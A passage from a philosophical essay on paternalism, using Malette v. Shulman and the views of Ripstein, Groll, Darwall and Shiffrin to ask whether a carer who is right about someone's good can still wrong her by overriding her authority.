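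About three hours later Malette's daughter arrived with her own husband and a church elder. She said her mother would not want the transfusions, and signed a document prohibiting them and a release of liability. Shulman continued the transfusions. He thought it was his professional duty, and he doubted that the card expressed what Malette now wanted. He reasoned that she might have left the faith, signed under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks, and that she might have changed her mind if a doctor had been able to tell her she was about to die. By midnight her condition was stable, and the next morning an air ambulance took her to Toronto, where she received no more transfusions. She recovered very well, and in June 1980 she sued.

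### What the courts found

The trial judge, Justice Donnelly, found no negligence. He found that Shulman had acted promptly, competently and from good motives, that the transfusions had done Malette no bodily harm, and that Shulman's treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life". Donnelly still held him liable for battery and awarded Malette $20,000, though he dismissed her claims against the hospital, its executive director and four nurses. In March 1990 the Court of Appeal upheld the whole decision in a judgment by Justice Robins.

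According to Robins, Shulman could lawfully have given the blood if there had been no card. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because the law assumes that a reasonable person would want the help. We can compare two women with the same injuries, only one of whom carries a card. The same doctor gives both of them the same blood, for the same reasons and with the same benefit, but only the woman with the card can sue him. Her card doesn't make the blood less beneficial or his reasoning about it worse, but it shows that she has refused the blood. Once he knows that, Robins says, he has no authority to substitute his decision for hers, even if he and most other people think hers is foolish.

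Shulman was right about what Malette's body needed, but it is less clear that he was right about her welfare, because Jehovah's Witnesses believe that accepting blood forfeits their chance of resurrection and eternal salvation. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a doctor who transfuses a Jehovah's Witness as an example of external paternalism, in which the helper considers a person's values mistaken by a standard that isn't the person's own. The paper contrasts this with the case of Mr R., who asks for his ventilator to be disconnected a few days after a riding accident has paralysed him. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Someone who wants to keep Mr R. alive can therefore appeal to values he has long held, whereas Shulman had no such values of Malette's to appeal to.

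This is a case of accurate care only if we suppose that Malette's religion is false and that she is better off alive, even counting her distress. The transfusion would still be a battery on the courts' reasoning, which did not depend on whether her beliefs about blood were true. But Malette would then resemble the pilgrim who risks his life for a sheep's bone, and on Feinberg's standard such a mistake might mean that her refusal was not voluntary enough.

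The law protected her more firmly than that. Donnelly held that the right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on understanding the risks of refusing. Robins thought it unnecessary to decide whether a refusal must ever be informed, and said only that the lack of medical advice couldn't cancel instructions meant for situations where advice is impossible. Requiring more information for consent than for refusal makes sense if the wrong is a trespass. Consent gives a doctor permission he would otherwise lack, so he has to make sure the patient knows what she is permitting. If she refuses, he still lacks that permission.

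The Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that Shulman could have treated Malette like any other emergency patient if he had had grounds for thinking that the card no longer expressed her wishes. Both courts accepted that his doubts were honest but found no evidence to support them. So a doctor could avoid liability if he had good reason to think she had changed her mind, but not just because he was right that she needed the blood.

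### Neither harm nor error

Robins defines battery as any intentional touching without consent that is harmful or "offensive to a person's reasonable sense of dignity", so a touch can be a battery without doing any harm. Robins adds that a doctor who treats a patient without first giving her the information she needs for informed consent is liable in battery, even if the treatment is skilful and benefits her.

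Trespass to land works similarly. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a collection of legal cases, includes *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 decision of the Supreme Court of North Carolina. The defendant had gone onto another man's unfenced land with a surveyor and surveyed part of it, claiming it as his own, but he marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry onto someone's land is a trespass and that the damage affects only how much the defendant has to pay.

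The North Carolina court also said that the law infers some damage from every such entry, even if it is only trodden grass. The owner didn't have to prove this damage, so he would have won even if the surveyors had left the grass untouched. The inference may still suggest that the judges were reluctant to recognise a wrong without any harm.

Trespass doesn't require a mistake either, and a mistake is usually no defence. *Trespass to land and intent required for trespass to land*, from the American Law Institute's ALI Adviser, describes the required intent as undemanding and largely separate from culpability. A trespasser must intend to be where he is, but he doesn't have to know that the land belongs to someone else. A surveyor who believes he owns the field is trespassing, and so is a neighbour who knows whose field it is and goes in to clear the drains.

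Malette's distress affected how much she could recover, but it didn't make the transfusion a battery. Donnelly awarded her $20,000 for mental and emotional suffering. Shulman argued on appeal that the battery was only technical and deserved nominal damages. Robins saw some merit in this but found the award within the proper range. Even if Robins had reduced it to a dollar, Shulman would still have committed a battery. Suppose another Jehovah's Witness had left her card at home. She might be just as distressed when she woke up and learned about the blood, but she would have no claim, because the doctor had no reason to think she would refuse.

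### What the law can show about morality

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, uses legal ideas but insists that her inquiry into rights is moral. She points out that we have some of our rights against one another only because a legal system has assigned them to us, such as her right that her neighbours not leave their garbage in front of her house except on Wednesdays. It would be a mistake to infer a deep truth about persons from such a rule, and we need some reason to think that the law of battery is different.

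However, courts make rules for all doctors, most of whom are fallible. If doctors could defend a forced treatment by showing that it had worked, patients would have little protection beforehand. Robins makes this argument when he says the patient's right would become meaningless if it gave way to conscientious medical judgment. As with Dworkin's rule against all interventions, this is a good reason to hold even an accurate doctor liable, but it doesn't show that he wronged his patient.

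A verdict of liability also doesn't show whether the wrong was justified. Someone could think that Shulman had to save Malette's life and also that he owed her $20,000. Robins disagrees, saying that Shulman was obliged to follow the card, but he reaches this conclusion by weighing interests. He says that Malette's interest in refusing "outweighs" the state's interests in preserving life and protecting the integrity of the medical profession, and that the right to refuse isn't absolute, since the state may sometimes require treatment to remove a threat to the community's health. The judgment is therefore poor evidence for Feinberg's view that a person's right always takes priority over her good.

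It is better evidence for the more modest claim that it can make sense for people to complain of being helped. The law has long allowed a patient to hold someone liable for treatment that was skilful, kind and good for her. The damages also go to the patient. If the only aim were to discipline doctors, the state could fine them and keep the money, whereas compensation makes more sense if the patient is the one they have wronged. This isn't conclusive, because a legal system might also pay patients to give them a reason to sue.

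The judgment also gives the insult view some support. Besides using the phrase about dignity, Robins says that transfusing a Jehovah's Witness against her explicit instructions would violate her right to control her own body and show disrespect for her religious values. But a doctor who transfuses the woman without a card shows her no disrespect, even if he privately thinks her religion absurd. And Shulman can be liable to Malette without having a low opinion of her intelligence or willpower. The disrespect seems to come from overriding a refusal she had the right to make.

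### A nap in someone else's bed

Religion and death are hard to set aside when thinking about Malette's case, but Arthur Ripstein's best-known example involves neither. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he imagines letting himself into your house to nap in your bed while you are out. He doesn't damage the lock, he brings his own sheets, and he leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off and may never find out, but he has wronged you. Ripstein uses such cases against Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind.

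Ripstein explains the wrong as use without authority. Someone can wrong you by damaging the means you have for pursuing your purposes, which are your body and your property, or by using them for a purpose you haven't authorised. The napper who sleeps in your bed without permission wrongs you in the second way, even though the bed is unharmed and you weren't going to use it that afternoon. In *Property and Sovereignty*, Ripstein describes ownership as an authority relation, in which the owner is entitled to tell other people what to do within the scope of what they own, including who may sleep in their bed.

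The napper only wants a rest, so he isn't a paternalist. But suppose your neighbour, a good plumber, lets himself in while you are out and mends a tap that has been dripping for months. On Ripstein's account he has still used your house without authority, even though he did it for your benefit. Similarly, Shulman may have been right about what the blood would do for Malette, but that didn't give him authority to transfuse her.

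One might object that the nap bothers us for reasons other than unauthorised use. A bed is an intimate place, and a stranger who can open your front door can come back. If the stranger had slept for an hour in a far corner of a thousand-acre ranch, few ranchers would feel wronged. Ripstein could answer, as Feinberg does about the fishing boat, that a small infringement is still an infringement. But then much of what makes the nap seem serious comes from privacy and security, not from the unauthorised use itself. The objection is less convincing about bodies. If a stranger on a night train briefly strokes a sleeping passenger's hand and she never knows, most people would say he wronged her, although he did no damage and had no plans to do it again.

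Ripstein holds that someone who touches an unconscious person takes over her powers for his own purposes. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, finds this odd, because a person in a coma surely has no power to do anything. Malette, likewise, couldn't have used her arm for any purpose of her own while Shulman was using it for his. Ripstein's defenders can reply that you weren't using the bed either, and that what matters is who may decide how it is used. This seems right, but it changes the explanation. Malette's body now matters because she has authority over it, even when she can't act with it, and she had exercised that authority by signing the card.

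Tadros also argues that interference with sovereignty can't be all that matters. If the criminal law could prevent harm only when someone's sovereignty was at stake, we would have trouble explaining what it owes to people who have no capacity for sovereignty. Someone who cruelly injures a newborn wrongs it, and we don't need to ask what the baby had authority to decide. Tadros concludes that we need the ideas of both harm and sovereignty to explain what the law may prohibit. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) similarly argues that neither principle has priority over the other. These arguments count against Ripstein's proposal to abandon the harm principle, but they don't help the plumber, because if there are two ways of wronging people, he has avoided only one of them.

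In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, Gardner asks where an owner's authority comes from. Ripstein says that your decisions about your body and property settle what others may do simply because they are yours, and that there are no independent reasons about what others should do for those decisions to reflect. Gardner replies that people can use this authority unwisely, as when someone in their early twenties has a giant squid tattooed across their whole face. He agrees that an unwise decision can still bind others, but he thinks wisdom may matter at the level of the whole system. Private property lets owners leave good homes empty and farmers ruin their land, but it may still lead to better use of things overall than any other arrangement, which could justify it.

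If Gardner is right, the plumber still trespasses, because the system gives you control of your house whether or not you look after your taps. But your authority would then depend on how well owners manage things compared with whoever might replace them. Gardner thinks a property system that did worse than the alternatives should, all else being equal, give way to one of them. He also allows a second justification, that it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than to act wisely. Someone who wants Malette's right to hold however good doctors become should prefer this second justification.

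### The doctor who decides that Bob may refuse

Ripstein explains what is wrong with using Malette's body, but Shulman also seems to have made a mistake in how he thought about her refusal. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, examines that mistake through two patients who have no religious objections. Bob has had a stroke and won't get enough nutrition to survive unless he has surgery to insert a feeding tube. He understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but he refuses because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Carl needs the same tube and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't understand the risks and benefits, and believes conspiracy theories about his doctor. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions.

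Suppose that neither man gets the tube. Bob's doctor and the person who decides on Carl's behalf may both explain that he doesn't want it. Groll thinks this identical explanation conceals two different roles that a person's will can play:

- A will is *structurally decisive* when it works like an order. It excludes the person's good from the doctor's deliberation instead of outweighing it.
- A will is *substantially decisive* when getting his way matters so much to the person's good that it outweighs everything else that is good or bad for him.

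Carl's will can only have the second role. Forcing surgery on him might traumatise him so badly that it would do him more harm than good. Groll also thinks it may be good in itself for Carl to shape his own life, even though he isn't competent to make medical decisions. Both considerations concern what is good for Carl, and the person deciding for him has to weigh them against the benefits of the tube.

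Groll then imagines Bob's doctor treating him the same way. She counts his wish as part of his good, finds that it tips the balance, and tells him she has decided that he shouldn't have the surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob is upset and replies that it was not her decision to make. She has done what he wanted because he wanted it, but she has still failed to respect his will.

Some made-up numbers illustrate Bob's complaint. If the tube would benefit him by 8, apart from his wishes, and being operated on against his will would make him worse off by 10, the doctor's total is −2 and she leaves him alone. If the tube would benefit him by 12, the total is +2 and she operates. Both totals could be accurate. But Bob avoids surgery in the first case only because the total happened to be negative. If the doctor had treated his refusal as an order, he would have avoided it in both cases.

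A person's will can also be evidence of what is good for him, a third role that is easy to confuse with Groll's second. A doctor might suspect from Bob's reluctance that the surgery would suit him less well than she had thought. Mill gives the will roughly this role when he says that people know their own circumstances best. If the doctor already knew everything about Bob's good, she would learn nothing new about it from his refusal. She would still have to count how much he would suffer from being overruled, so his will would still affect her assessment of what is best for him. But it would bind her regardless of that assessment only if it counted as an order.

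Groll illustrates the difference by comparing testimony with orders. It makes no sense to say, "I know that what you are telling me is false, but your saying it gives me a reason to believe it," but it makes perfect sense to say, "I know that no good will come of what you demand, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it." The more a doctor knows about feeding tubes, the less weight she should give to Bob's opinions about them. But his refusal is a demand, so her knowledge doesn't reduce its force.

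This explains what a doctor with correct medical judgment does wrong if he gives Malette blood. He treats her need for blood as though it could override her refusal. Shulman's doubts about whether she still meant what the card said were at least relevant, even if groundless, because they concerned whether her refusal was still in force.

It also extends the complaint beyond trespass. The doctor who weighs Bob's wishes and leaves him alone hasn't touched him, so no court would find her liable for battery. If she wrongs him, she does so only in how she deliberates. People who doubt that Alfred's murderous motive makes it wrong to give his wife the cure may think the doctor has treated Bob rudely but not wronged him. They can still accept Groll's view of a doctor who goes on to operate.

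### Darwall on failing to respect authority

Stephen Darwall, whose distinction between appraisal and recognition respect Fox uses, had already identified much the same fault. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006), he argues that the main objection to paternalism is that people who benefit us against our wishes fail to respect our authority to demand, within certain limits, that they let us make our own choices. He gives this more weight than the objection that such people are often wrong about what benefits us.

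Darwall's wider theory explains what this authority involves. If a man is standing on your foot, you might tell him that it hurts and that it would be better if the pain stopped. Anybody could give him that reason, and its strength depends on how much your foot hurts. You could also demand that he get off. This gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, which comes from your authority to make the demand and his accountability to you. He would have to move even if he were a physiotherapist and his weight were doing your foot some good.

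Malette's card made a demand of this kind on whoever treated her. On Darwall's account, a doctor who ignores it because she needs blood may care about her deeply, but he treats her refusal as one more fact about the patient. This is disrespectful whether or not he is right about the blood. Unlike Quong, Darwall doesn't have to find fault with a true judgment about her abilities. A doctor could think Malette sensible about everything except blood and still fail to recognise her authority.

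Groll acknowledges his debt to Darwall's second-personal reasons and Raz's exclusionary reasons. He reports that Raz thinks we can ultimately explain authority in terms of something else, while Darwall thinks we can't. This limits what Darwall can say to a doctor who doubts that Malette had any authority to refuse the transfusion. Darwall can show the doctor that he already makes and accepts demands of this kind, for instance when somebody stands on his foot. Darwall can't derive Malette's authority from the good it does, and he wouldn't want to, since the doctor might then reply that in her case it did none.

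### Whether disrespect needs a domain

Suppose Malette's card had also demanded that the hospital give no blood to the patient in the next bed. Shulman could have ignored that demand without disrespecting her, because she had authority over what went into her own veins but not her neighbour's. This would be true even if both demands were equally sincere and important to her. Darwall acknowledges such limits with the phrase "within certain limits", but we can't find them using a theory of respect, because we have to know what a person may decide before we can tell whether someone who ignored her decision disrespected her.

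Groll sees the same problem. It might be good for him to have $100 from your wallet, but his wanting it gives him no claim to it. He therefore considers a narrower principle, close to the right he later defended in Fatima's case. Under this principle, a person whose will is intact has authority only over what others do solely for her good. But this still assumes that she has a domain, now defined as her own good, over which she and not others has authority.

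To see whether he can avoid such assumptions, Groll compares two employers. Eleanor surveys her staff about banning trans fats from the company cafeteria. They unanimously oppose the ban, for no particularly good reason, but she introduces it anyway for the sake of their health. Zella's staff petition her for the same ban for the sake of their health, and she introduces it because she is convinced that it would be good for them. Neither employer treats the employees' will as an order. Groll thinks Eleanor acts impermissibly and Zella doesn't. If employees had authority over decisions that others make for their good, Zella would also be at fault, and if they lacked it, Eleanor wouldn't be at fault.

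Groll therefore prefers to explain the difference by the employers' attitudes. Eleanor overrules her employees partly because she believes they are failing to exercise sound judgment, while Zella has no such belief. On this account, paternalism towards someone with an intact will is impermissible when the paternalist acts partly on such a belief. Carl's case is different because he lacks the capacity for sound judgment about the tube, rather than failing to exercise it. The account doesn't depend on what the employees have a right to decide, and Groll thinks talk of rights would be out of place in a cafeteria.

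But this brings back the accuracy objection. Groll admits that paternalists are often justified in believing that someone will judge badly, and that most of us think they shouldn't interfere even then. He says it is hard to explain why, and that doing so would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. Suppose Eleanor is right that her staff are judging badly about trans fats. Appealing to her attitude doesn't yet explain what is wrong with acting on a true belief, while appealing to authority does, but only if the employees have authority over the matter.

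In his later work on Fatima's concert, Groll chose the explanation that relies on authority. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, replies that Groll appeals to the wrong right. They disagree about what the right covers, which suggests that both still have to say what belongs to the person, even though they appeal to respect.

It isn't circular for Darwall or Groll to assume a domain if they have an independent reason for drawing it where they do. Malette's case needs little independent argument, because hardly anyone denies that a competent adult has some special say over what goes into her veins. Eleanor's cafeteria needs much more, because the kitchen is hers and Groll thinks she could have banned trans fats to save money without wronging anyone. If her employees have a complaint when she is right about their health, it must be that looking after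 their health was their business rather than hers.

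## The bungled question at the conference: Shiffrin's proper domain

Shiffrin builds her account of paternalism around the idea that some things are a person's own business, and one of her examples involves neither a person's body nor property. A philosopher has given a talk at a conference and is taking questions. A man in the audience has an important question that is central to the talk, but he is asking it badly. A colleague sees how good the question is and fears that the speaker will never address it in this form, so she cuts in and asks it much more clearly. As Fox retells the case, Shiffrin stipulates that the man still has the floor and hasn't gone on too long or broken any other convention of such discussions.

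The colleague may be right about everything she considered, including that this was the question the man meant to ask and that her wording was better. We can add, as Fox does, that the man has a terrible history of public speaking and was bound to mangle it. Even if the speaker gives the proper answer the man wanted, the man can still object that he was the one asking the question.

### The definition

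Fox quotes Shiffrin's definition from *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). A behaves paternalistically towards B, by acting or by failing to act, when the behaviour meets four conditions:

- (a) A aims to affect B or B's sphere of legitimate agency, or aims to avoid affecting them.
- (b) The behaviour involves substituting A's judgment or agency for B's.
- (c) It is directed at B's own interests, or at matters that are legitimately under B's control.
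- (d) A acts on the grounds that A's judgment or agency in these matters is, or is likely to be, better than B's in some respect.

Condition (a) excludes accidents. If the colleague had started talking because she hadn't noticed the man on the far side of the room, she would have interrupted him without aiming to affect anything that was his. His sphere of legitimate agency consists of the things that are his to decide or do, and for a minute or two it includes putting his question in his own words.

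Condition (b) uses the word "substituting", which Groll discusses in Gerald Dworkin's work and contrasts with a substitution in ice hockey, where one player simply comes on after another. A paternalist doesn't need to replace a judgment that the other person has already made. The colleague could have jumped in before the man had settled on any wording. And if he had talked over her and finished his question, nobody would say that he had substituted his question for hers. Groll concludes that the substitution is metaphorically geographical, because A puts a judgment where it doesn't belong. Condition (b) therefore already assumes that the place belongs to B.

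Under condition (c), the matter may be either one of B's interests, such as Fatima's hearing, or something B controls that has little to do with B's welfare, such as a turn to speak.

A paternalist can meet condition (d) by thinking that she knows better what to do, or only that she would do it better. The colleague thinks the second. She and the man agree about what to ask, just as Malcolm agreed with Angus that Angus should quit smoking. The condition doesn't require her opinion to be false. But if she had cut in only to show off, with no view about which of them would put the question better, she would have been rude without being paternalistic.

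### Two requirements that Shiffrin drops

On many definitions, a paternalist restricts someone's liberty. Spector (2006), in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*, explains why this fits contract law badly. Feinberg describes legal paternalism as state coercion that protects people from harming themselves. But a court that declines to enforce a harmful loan agreement is refusing to coerce the borrower on the lender's behalf. Many lawyers and philosophers still call this refusal paternalistic, and Shiffrin's definition can include it because the definition covers omissions. Her definition can also include Rob's act of hiding his own keys from Fatima. The man at the conference loses very little liberty, since he can talk over his colleague or put his hand up again.

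Shiffrin also drops the requirement that the paternalist act for the other person's good. Fox says the colleague might cut in because she is embarrassed for the man and wants to end his ordeal, or because she wants the audience to hear the answer. In Fox's view, only the first motive would make her a paternalist. Shiffrin counts both as paternalism, because she thinks we should have the same moral reaction whenever someone judges another person's agency to be inferior and then intrudes on that person's legitimate sphere. The man's own complaint gives Shiffrin some support, since he can object that it was his turn without knowing whether his colleague pitied him.

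### Three failures of respect

Shiffrin says that paternalist behaviour shows a failure to respect one of three things: the person's capacity to judge, their capacity to act, or the "propriety" of their control over a sphere that is legitimately theirs. Stipulating that the carer is right affects each differently.

The colleague doesn't seem to fail in the first way. She admires the man's judgment, which is why she wants his question answered.

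She does think badly of his capacity to act, or at least to speak in public, but we have supposed that this opinion is true and well supported. If disrespecting a capacity means rating it too low, she hasn't disrespected his, and Enoch's question about what could be wrong with an accurate belief has no good answer here. Respecting a capacity might instead mean letting someone use it, however badly. People who stammer often ask listeners not to finish their sentences, even when the listener guesses the right word. The listener may also know how long the sentence would otherwise take, but the speaker objects to being interrupted while still speaking. This is a good complaint, but it is about whose sentence it is to finish, so it belongs with the third failure.

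The colleague's accuracy doesn't help her with the third failure, because what she is right about has no bearing on whose turn it was. Under the conventions of the discussion, the man had the floor because he had put up his hand and the chair had called on him, and he would have had it even if he had been the worst speaker in the room. She could answer this complaint only by being right about something else, for instance that his time had run out or that he had turned to her for help.

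*Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea of substitution to a decision with more at stake. Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where to study, and she acts to give her own judgment more influence over where Ursula goes. Ursula may admit that Tina would choose more wisely, but she is unlikely to admit that this entitles Tina to guide her choices in matters that mainly concern Ursula. Her reluctance doesn't prove that she is right, but it shows that the two claims are different, and that someone could prove the first to her without giving any argument for the second.

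Shiffrin's phrase leaves one kind of carer hard to classify. Suppose the colleague knows that the man has the floor, feels bad about taking it, and cuts in anyway because she thinks the answer matters more. If respecting his control is only a matter of attitude, she may have respected it. An accurate guardian with good manners could then avoid all three failures. Shiffrin's defenders should say that respecting someone's control includes leaving it with them. On that reading, the reluctant colleague still does the man a pro tanto wrong, which the importance of the answer can at most justify. Her reluctance makes the act less insulting, and he will probably find it easier to forgive.

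### Rival or mixture

Shiffrin also says that paternalism conveys a special insult to autonomous agents, which sounds like the insult view. Spector reads her that way. He takes condition (d) to mean that a paternalistic government must regard its judgment as superior to its citizens', and he calls this insulting and humiliating in itself.

That seems to misidentify the source of the insult. Condition (d) requires only a belief in some relevant superiority, and people often hold such beliefs about one another. In one variation on the conference case, the session chair, whose job includes restating muddled questions, has the same opinion of the man as the colleague did and uses the same words. The man may be embarrassed, but he can't complain that the chair took his turn. In another, the colleague interrupts to show off. She has no opinion of how well he speaks, but he can still complain that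 she took his turn. So a low opinion of him is neither sufficient nor necessary for that complaint.

Shiffrin's wording supports this reading. Spector quotes her saying that paternalism expresses too little respect for the "capacities, powers, and entitlements" of an autonomous agent. Quong would also be interested in capacities, but he doesn't mention entitlements in his definition. Shiffrin also joins the three failures with "or", so a carer who fails only in the third way has still failed to respect the person.

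The low opinion does matter in other cases. Malcolm would not have wronged Angus by buying the same cartons to smoke himself. Shiffrin says that someone can behave paternalistically while acting entirely within her own rights, if her only motive is disrespect for another person's agency over that person's own concerns and she aims to get round that agency. Without the low opinion, there would be nothing to object to in such a case.

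Shiffrin's account therefore combines trespass and insult, but the domain is more basic. Quong thinks a judgment about someone's abilities demeans that person's moral status, whereas Shiffrin thinks acting on the judgment is disrespectful when the matter is legitimately the other person's. On her account, a carer who acts on an accurate judgment still insults the other person as well as trespassing, because the matter is still that person's.

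### Refusing to help

In her discussion of contracts, Shiffrin explains why people have plenty of freedom to decline to help one another, even though they may seem to have very little if a paternalist can act within her own rights and can do so by omission.

Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a court may refuse to enforce a contract with grossly unfair terms, such as a loan at an abusive rate of interest. The most common defence is the paternalistic one that the court should protect the borrower from her own bad bargain. Shiffrin wants to defend the doctrine without treating the borrower like a child. She makes this harder by assuming the borrower is a responsible adult who signed voluntarily and knew enough about the terms.

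Shiffrin answers that the judge may be thinking about her own conduct. To enforce the contract, the judge would have to put the state's power behind the lender, and so take part in the exploitation. If she refuses for this reason, Shiffrin says, she "legitimately exercises moral judgment about herself and her range of activity". The judge's own domain includes the choice of what to lend her power to.

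In a more everyday example from Shiffrin, a smoker asks you to buy him cigarettes, and you refuse because you don't think you should do anything substantial to further his addiction. Spector explains that Shiffrin treats this as a side constraint, so it would still apply if you could predict that somebody else would buy him more cigarettes than you would, or worse ones. This is a useful test of motive, because a person concerned only with the smoker's health would have to take the prediction seriously, and might buy him one packet to keep him from getting two.

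In another pair of cases, A and B ask C to help with a deal that C considers unfair to B. In the first, C refuses because she would be taking part in exploitation. In the second, C thinks that B's consent leaves A alone responsible for any exploitation, but she refuses anyway to protect B. Only the second refusal is paternalist on Shiffrin's account, although B loses the same help in both. In the first case, C doesn't have to think that she judges B's interests better than he does, and she could even agree that this is the best deal he will find. In the second, she uses her control over her own help to reopen B's decision, even if she is right that the deal is bad for him.

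Rob may therefore have a defence. If he hid his keys mainly because he didn't want to contribute to Fatima's hearing loss, Groll allows that he may not have been acting paternalistically, at least not straightforwardly. Malcolm would have had a similar defence if Angus had asked him to buy cigarettes and he had refused. But nobody had asked him to supply any, so he had no help to withhold, and he involved himself only by going round the shops.

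Spector has two main objections to the contract argument. The first is that it covers only refusals to enforce. Sometimes a court changes the terms instead, for instance by reducing the interest rate and holding both parties to the new one. A judge who does this is intervening, and she is exercising her judgment over something that belongs to the parties, unless the contract belongs to the state, in which case no interference with any contract could be paternalistic and Shiffrin's distinction would disappear. Shiffrin avoids the difficulty by leaving such cases out. She describes the doctrine as a shield for the borrower, who can resist enforcement but can't claim damages for the unfair offer or recover what she has already paid.

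Spector's second objection is about consent. B agrees to the deal in both of Shiffrin's cases, and in the second case C thinks that B's agreement relieves her of responsibility. Spector asks why it shouldn't do so in the first case too. He also doubts that terms can be unfair if someone has given free and informed consent to them, except in unusual circumstances. If the judge wouldn't be implicated in any wrong, her ordinary duty to enforce contracts would apply.

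This problem is more serious for the judge than for a friend. A friend needs no special excuse to stay out of a deal he finds shabby, even one that violates nobody's rights. But the lender has some claim on the court, and Shiffrin has to explain why unfair terms defeat that claim when the borrower accepted them. She thinks the state would have reason to refuse even if enforcing such contracts were more efficient and left more wealth to redistribute. If her explanation fails, the doctrine needs another defence, but people may still refuse to help for reasons that concern their own conduct.

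### How far each view reaches

Shiffrin's account covers some acts that Ripstein's account of trespass does not, but it leaves out some that he would condemn. The table applies both accounts to earlier examples, assuming nobody has given permission.

| Act | Trespass on body or property | Paternalism on Shiffrin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger naps in your bed | Yes | No |
| A plumber lets himself in and mends your tap because he thinks you'll never manage it | Yes | Yes |
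| Rob hides Fatima's keys to save her hearing | Yes | Yes |
| Rob hides his own keys to save her hearing | No | Yes |
| Malcolm buys up Angus's brand to help him quit | No | Yes |
| Malcolm buys up Angus's brand to smoke it | No | No |

The conference case falls between the two. The colleague doesn't touch the man or anything he owns, but he briefly has authority over the floor, and she uses it without asking. Someone with a broader view of trespass than Ripstein's could condemn her too.

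The cigarette case separates the views more clearly, because Angus has no authority over the shelves. On Shiffrin's account, Angus's complaint is about what Malcolm did in his place. Angus had decided to quit and meant to do it by resisting temptation at the counter. Malcolm thought he would be better than Angus at keeping Angus away from cigarettes, so he made that resistance unnecessary. Carrying out a decision to quit seems to be as much a person's own business as making it. If so, Malcolm substituted his agency for Angus's, and his accurate judgment of Angus's willpower only explains why he did it.

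However, Shiffrin remarks that paternalism can occur without violating any distinct right, which makes it unclear what kind of complaint Angus has. Malcolm may have wronged him, or may only have acted from a disrespectful motive. Groll finds the remark confusing and thinks that, given everything else Shiffrin says, it would be natural for her to hold that people have a right against this kind of substitution.

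Sheintul describes such a right, which protects people against others "taking over" matters within their sphere of legitimate agency. Following George Tsai, she counts interfering, intruding, circumventing, supplanting and replacing as ways of taking over, and she adds ignoring. "Circumventing" describes Malcolm well. Without claiming that people have this right, she says that if hard paternalism always infringes some particular right, this is a better candidate than Groll's right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for one's own good.

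Her main evidence concerns presents. Sam tells his co-worker Amy that he enjoys reading, and she buys him a book for his birthday simply to please him. Groll thinks she needs Sam's authorisation, but that we can normally presume it. Sheintul replies that Sam hasn't expressly given any, and that co-workers are hardly close enough for us to presume it. Groll's view would then imply that Amy infringed Sam's right, even if permissibly, and owes him something like an apology, which Sheintul finds absurd. In a second version, Sam says that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, but Amy thinks he is missing out and gives him one anyway. Sheintul says that Amy now wrongs him, because it is for Sam to decide what presents he is comfortable receiving, and she has ignored his decision.

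Even if Amy is right and Sam ends up glad he opened the book, Sheintul's verdict wouldn't change. But the example also shows how heavily that verdict depends on the word "ignoring". Amy spent her own money, and Sam was free never to read the book, so she took over his decision only in a very weak sense, if at all. It may be better to call her inconsiderate and to reserve talk of rights for cases in which the other person ends up with less control.

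Malcolm's case avoids this difficulty but raises an older one. Nobody circumvents another person's agency by accident. Malcolm circumvents Angus's agency if he does the shopping to help him, but only gets in his way if he does it as a smoker. So anyone who doubts that a motive can make a permissible act wrong will be suspicious of the right that Malcolm infringes. The right against trespass isn't open to this objection, because the plumber uses your house without permission whatever his reasons. Shiffrin's account covers more cases than Ripstein's partly because it relies on motives, which also makes its verdict on Malcolm less secure than its verdict on Rob when he hides Fatima's keys.

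### Whether the net is too wide

Quong criticises Shiffrin's account as too broad, because he thinks a paternalist's intentions must be focused on the person she pushes aside. Fox agrees but argues that Quong's own definition doesn't exclude the colleague either. She is trying to advance an aim that she and the man share, so she can satisfy the definition without caring about him. Fox thinks it odd to call her paternalistic, since part of treating someone like a child is caring about them.

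Ordinary usage supports Quong and Fox on the word "paternalism". If the colleague wanted only to hear the answer, most people would call her pushy rather than paternalistic. But Fox doesn't deny that the man has a complaint. He says that the colleague usurps the man's place and calls her behaviour a pure form of insult. If the question is whether being right excuses her, it makes little difference whether her fault is paternalism or something closely related. Shiffrin's broad definition has an advantage here, because it shows that the man's complaint about his turn doesn't depend on her wanting to help him.

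In Fox's other, harder example, social workers take children away from a struggling household. They act mainly for the children's sake, but raising children is normally up to the parents, and the social workers have judged these parents unable to do it. Fox says that on Shiffrin's account this is paternalism towards the parents, which again seems the wrong word.

Shiffrin could reply that condition (c) requires the matter to lie *legitimately* within the parents' control. Fox himself says that sufficiently bad parents forfeit the right to decide for their children. If these parents have forfeited it, the condition isn't met, and the social workers are not paternalists on her definition. If they haven't, the social workers have taken over something that was still the parents' to do, and the parents are entitled to object whether or not we call it paternalism.

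Parents hold their authority at least partly for their children's benefit, and can lose it by using it badly enough. So a social worker who is right about how badly parents are doing may also be right that the decision is no longer theirs. Authority over one's own life doesn't seem to lapse so easily, and on Feinberg's view a competent adult can't lose it by choosing badly. Shiffrin's definition treats both kinds of control alike, although accuracy can matter to control over one's children in a way that it doesn't to control over one's own life.

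Another episode that Fox imagines at the conference suggests that Shiffrin's account may be broad where it should be. A friend of the man's tells the colleague off and gives the man back the floor. Fox says it would hardly be surprising if the man felt even more patronised by this than by the original interruption, and he attributes the reaction to the danger to the friendship. Shiffrin's account offers a simpler explanation. It was for the man to decide whether to make a fuss, and his friend decided for him, even if she was right that he would never have stood up for himself.

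### Where the boundary runs

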